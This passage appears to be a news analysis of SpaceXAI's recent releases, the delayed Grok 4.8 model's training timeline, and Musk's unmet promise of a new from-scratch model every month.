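SpaceXAI has mostly released tools and updates since September 21. Big Hat Group lists a speech API, price cuts of up to 50% on tools for agents, and version 1.3.0 of Grok Bot, which added support for the recruiting software Ashby. On November 19 the company ended API support for an older coding model, grok-build-0.1.

The next main model is Grok 4.8. On September 14, a week before Grok 4.7 came out, Musk said it would have 2.5 trillion parameters, finish training that week and then start reinforcement learning. On November 10, he reported that the model had reached reinforcement learning. He did not say when that stage had started, but if it started around then, it was about seven weeks late. The team had also revised the supervised fine-tuning examples and planned a limited rollout, according to EconoTimes.

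The software rewrite that Musk partly blamed for the delay took six to eight months, according to 新智元, and engineers who had written software for Starlink and Starship worked on it. Such a rewrite delays the first model that depends on it but should speed up later ones, so Grok 4.8's delay may not be typical.

Grok 4.5 came out 44 days after Musk announced the end of pretraining, and Grok 4.7 took 57 to 63 days if its pretraining ended on schedule. At the same pace, Grok 4.8 would have come out between October 28 and November 22, but several versions of it were still in beta in early December. When a user asked Musk on November 10 whether Grok 4.8 would beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5, he said no.

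SpaceXAI has also fallen short of a broader promise Musk made in June. According to IANS, he said the company would release a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. From July to November it released two, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7. Grok 4.6 almost certainly reused Grok 4.5's base model, so it does not count, and no new main model came out in October or November.
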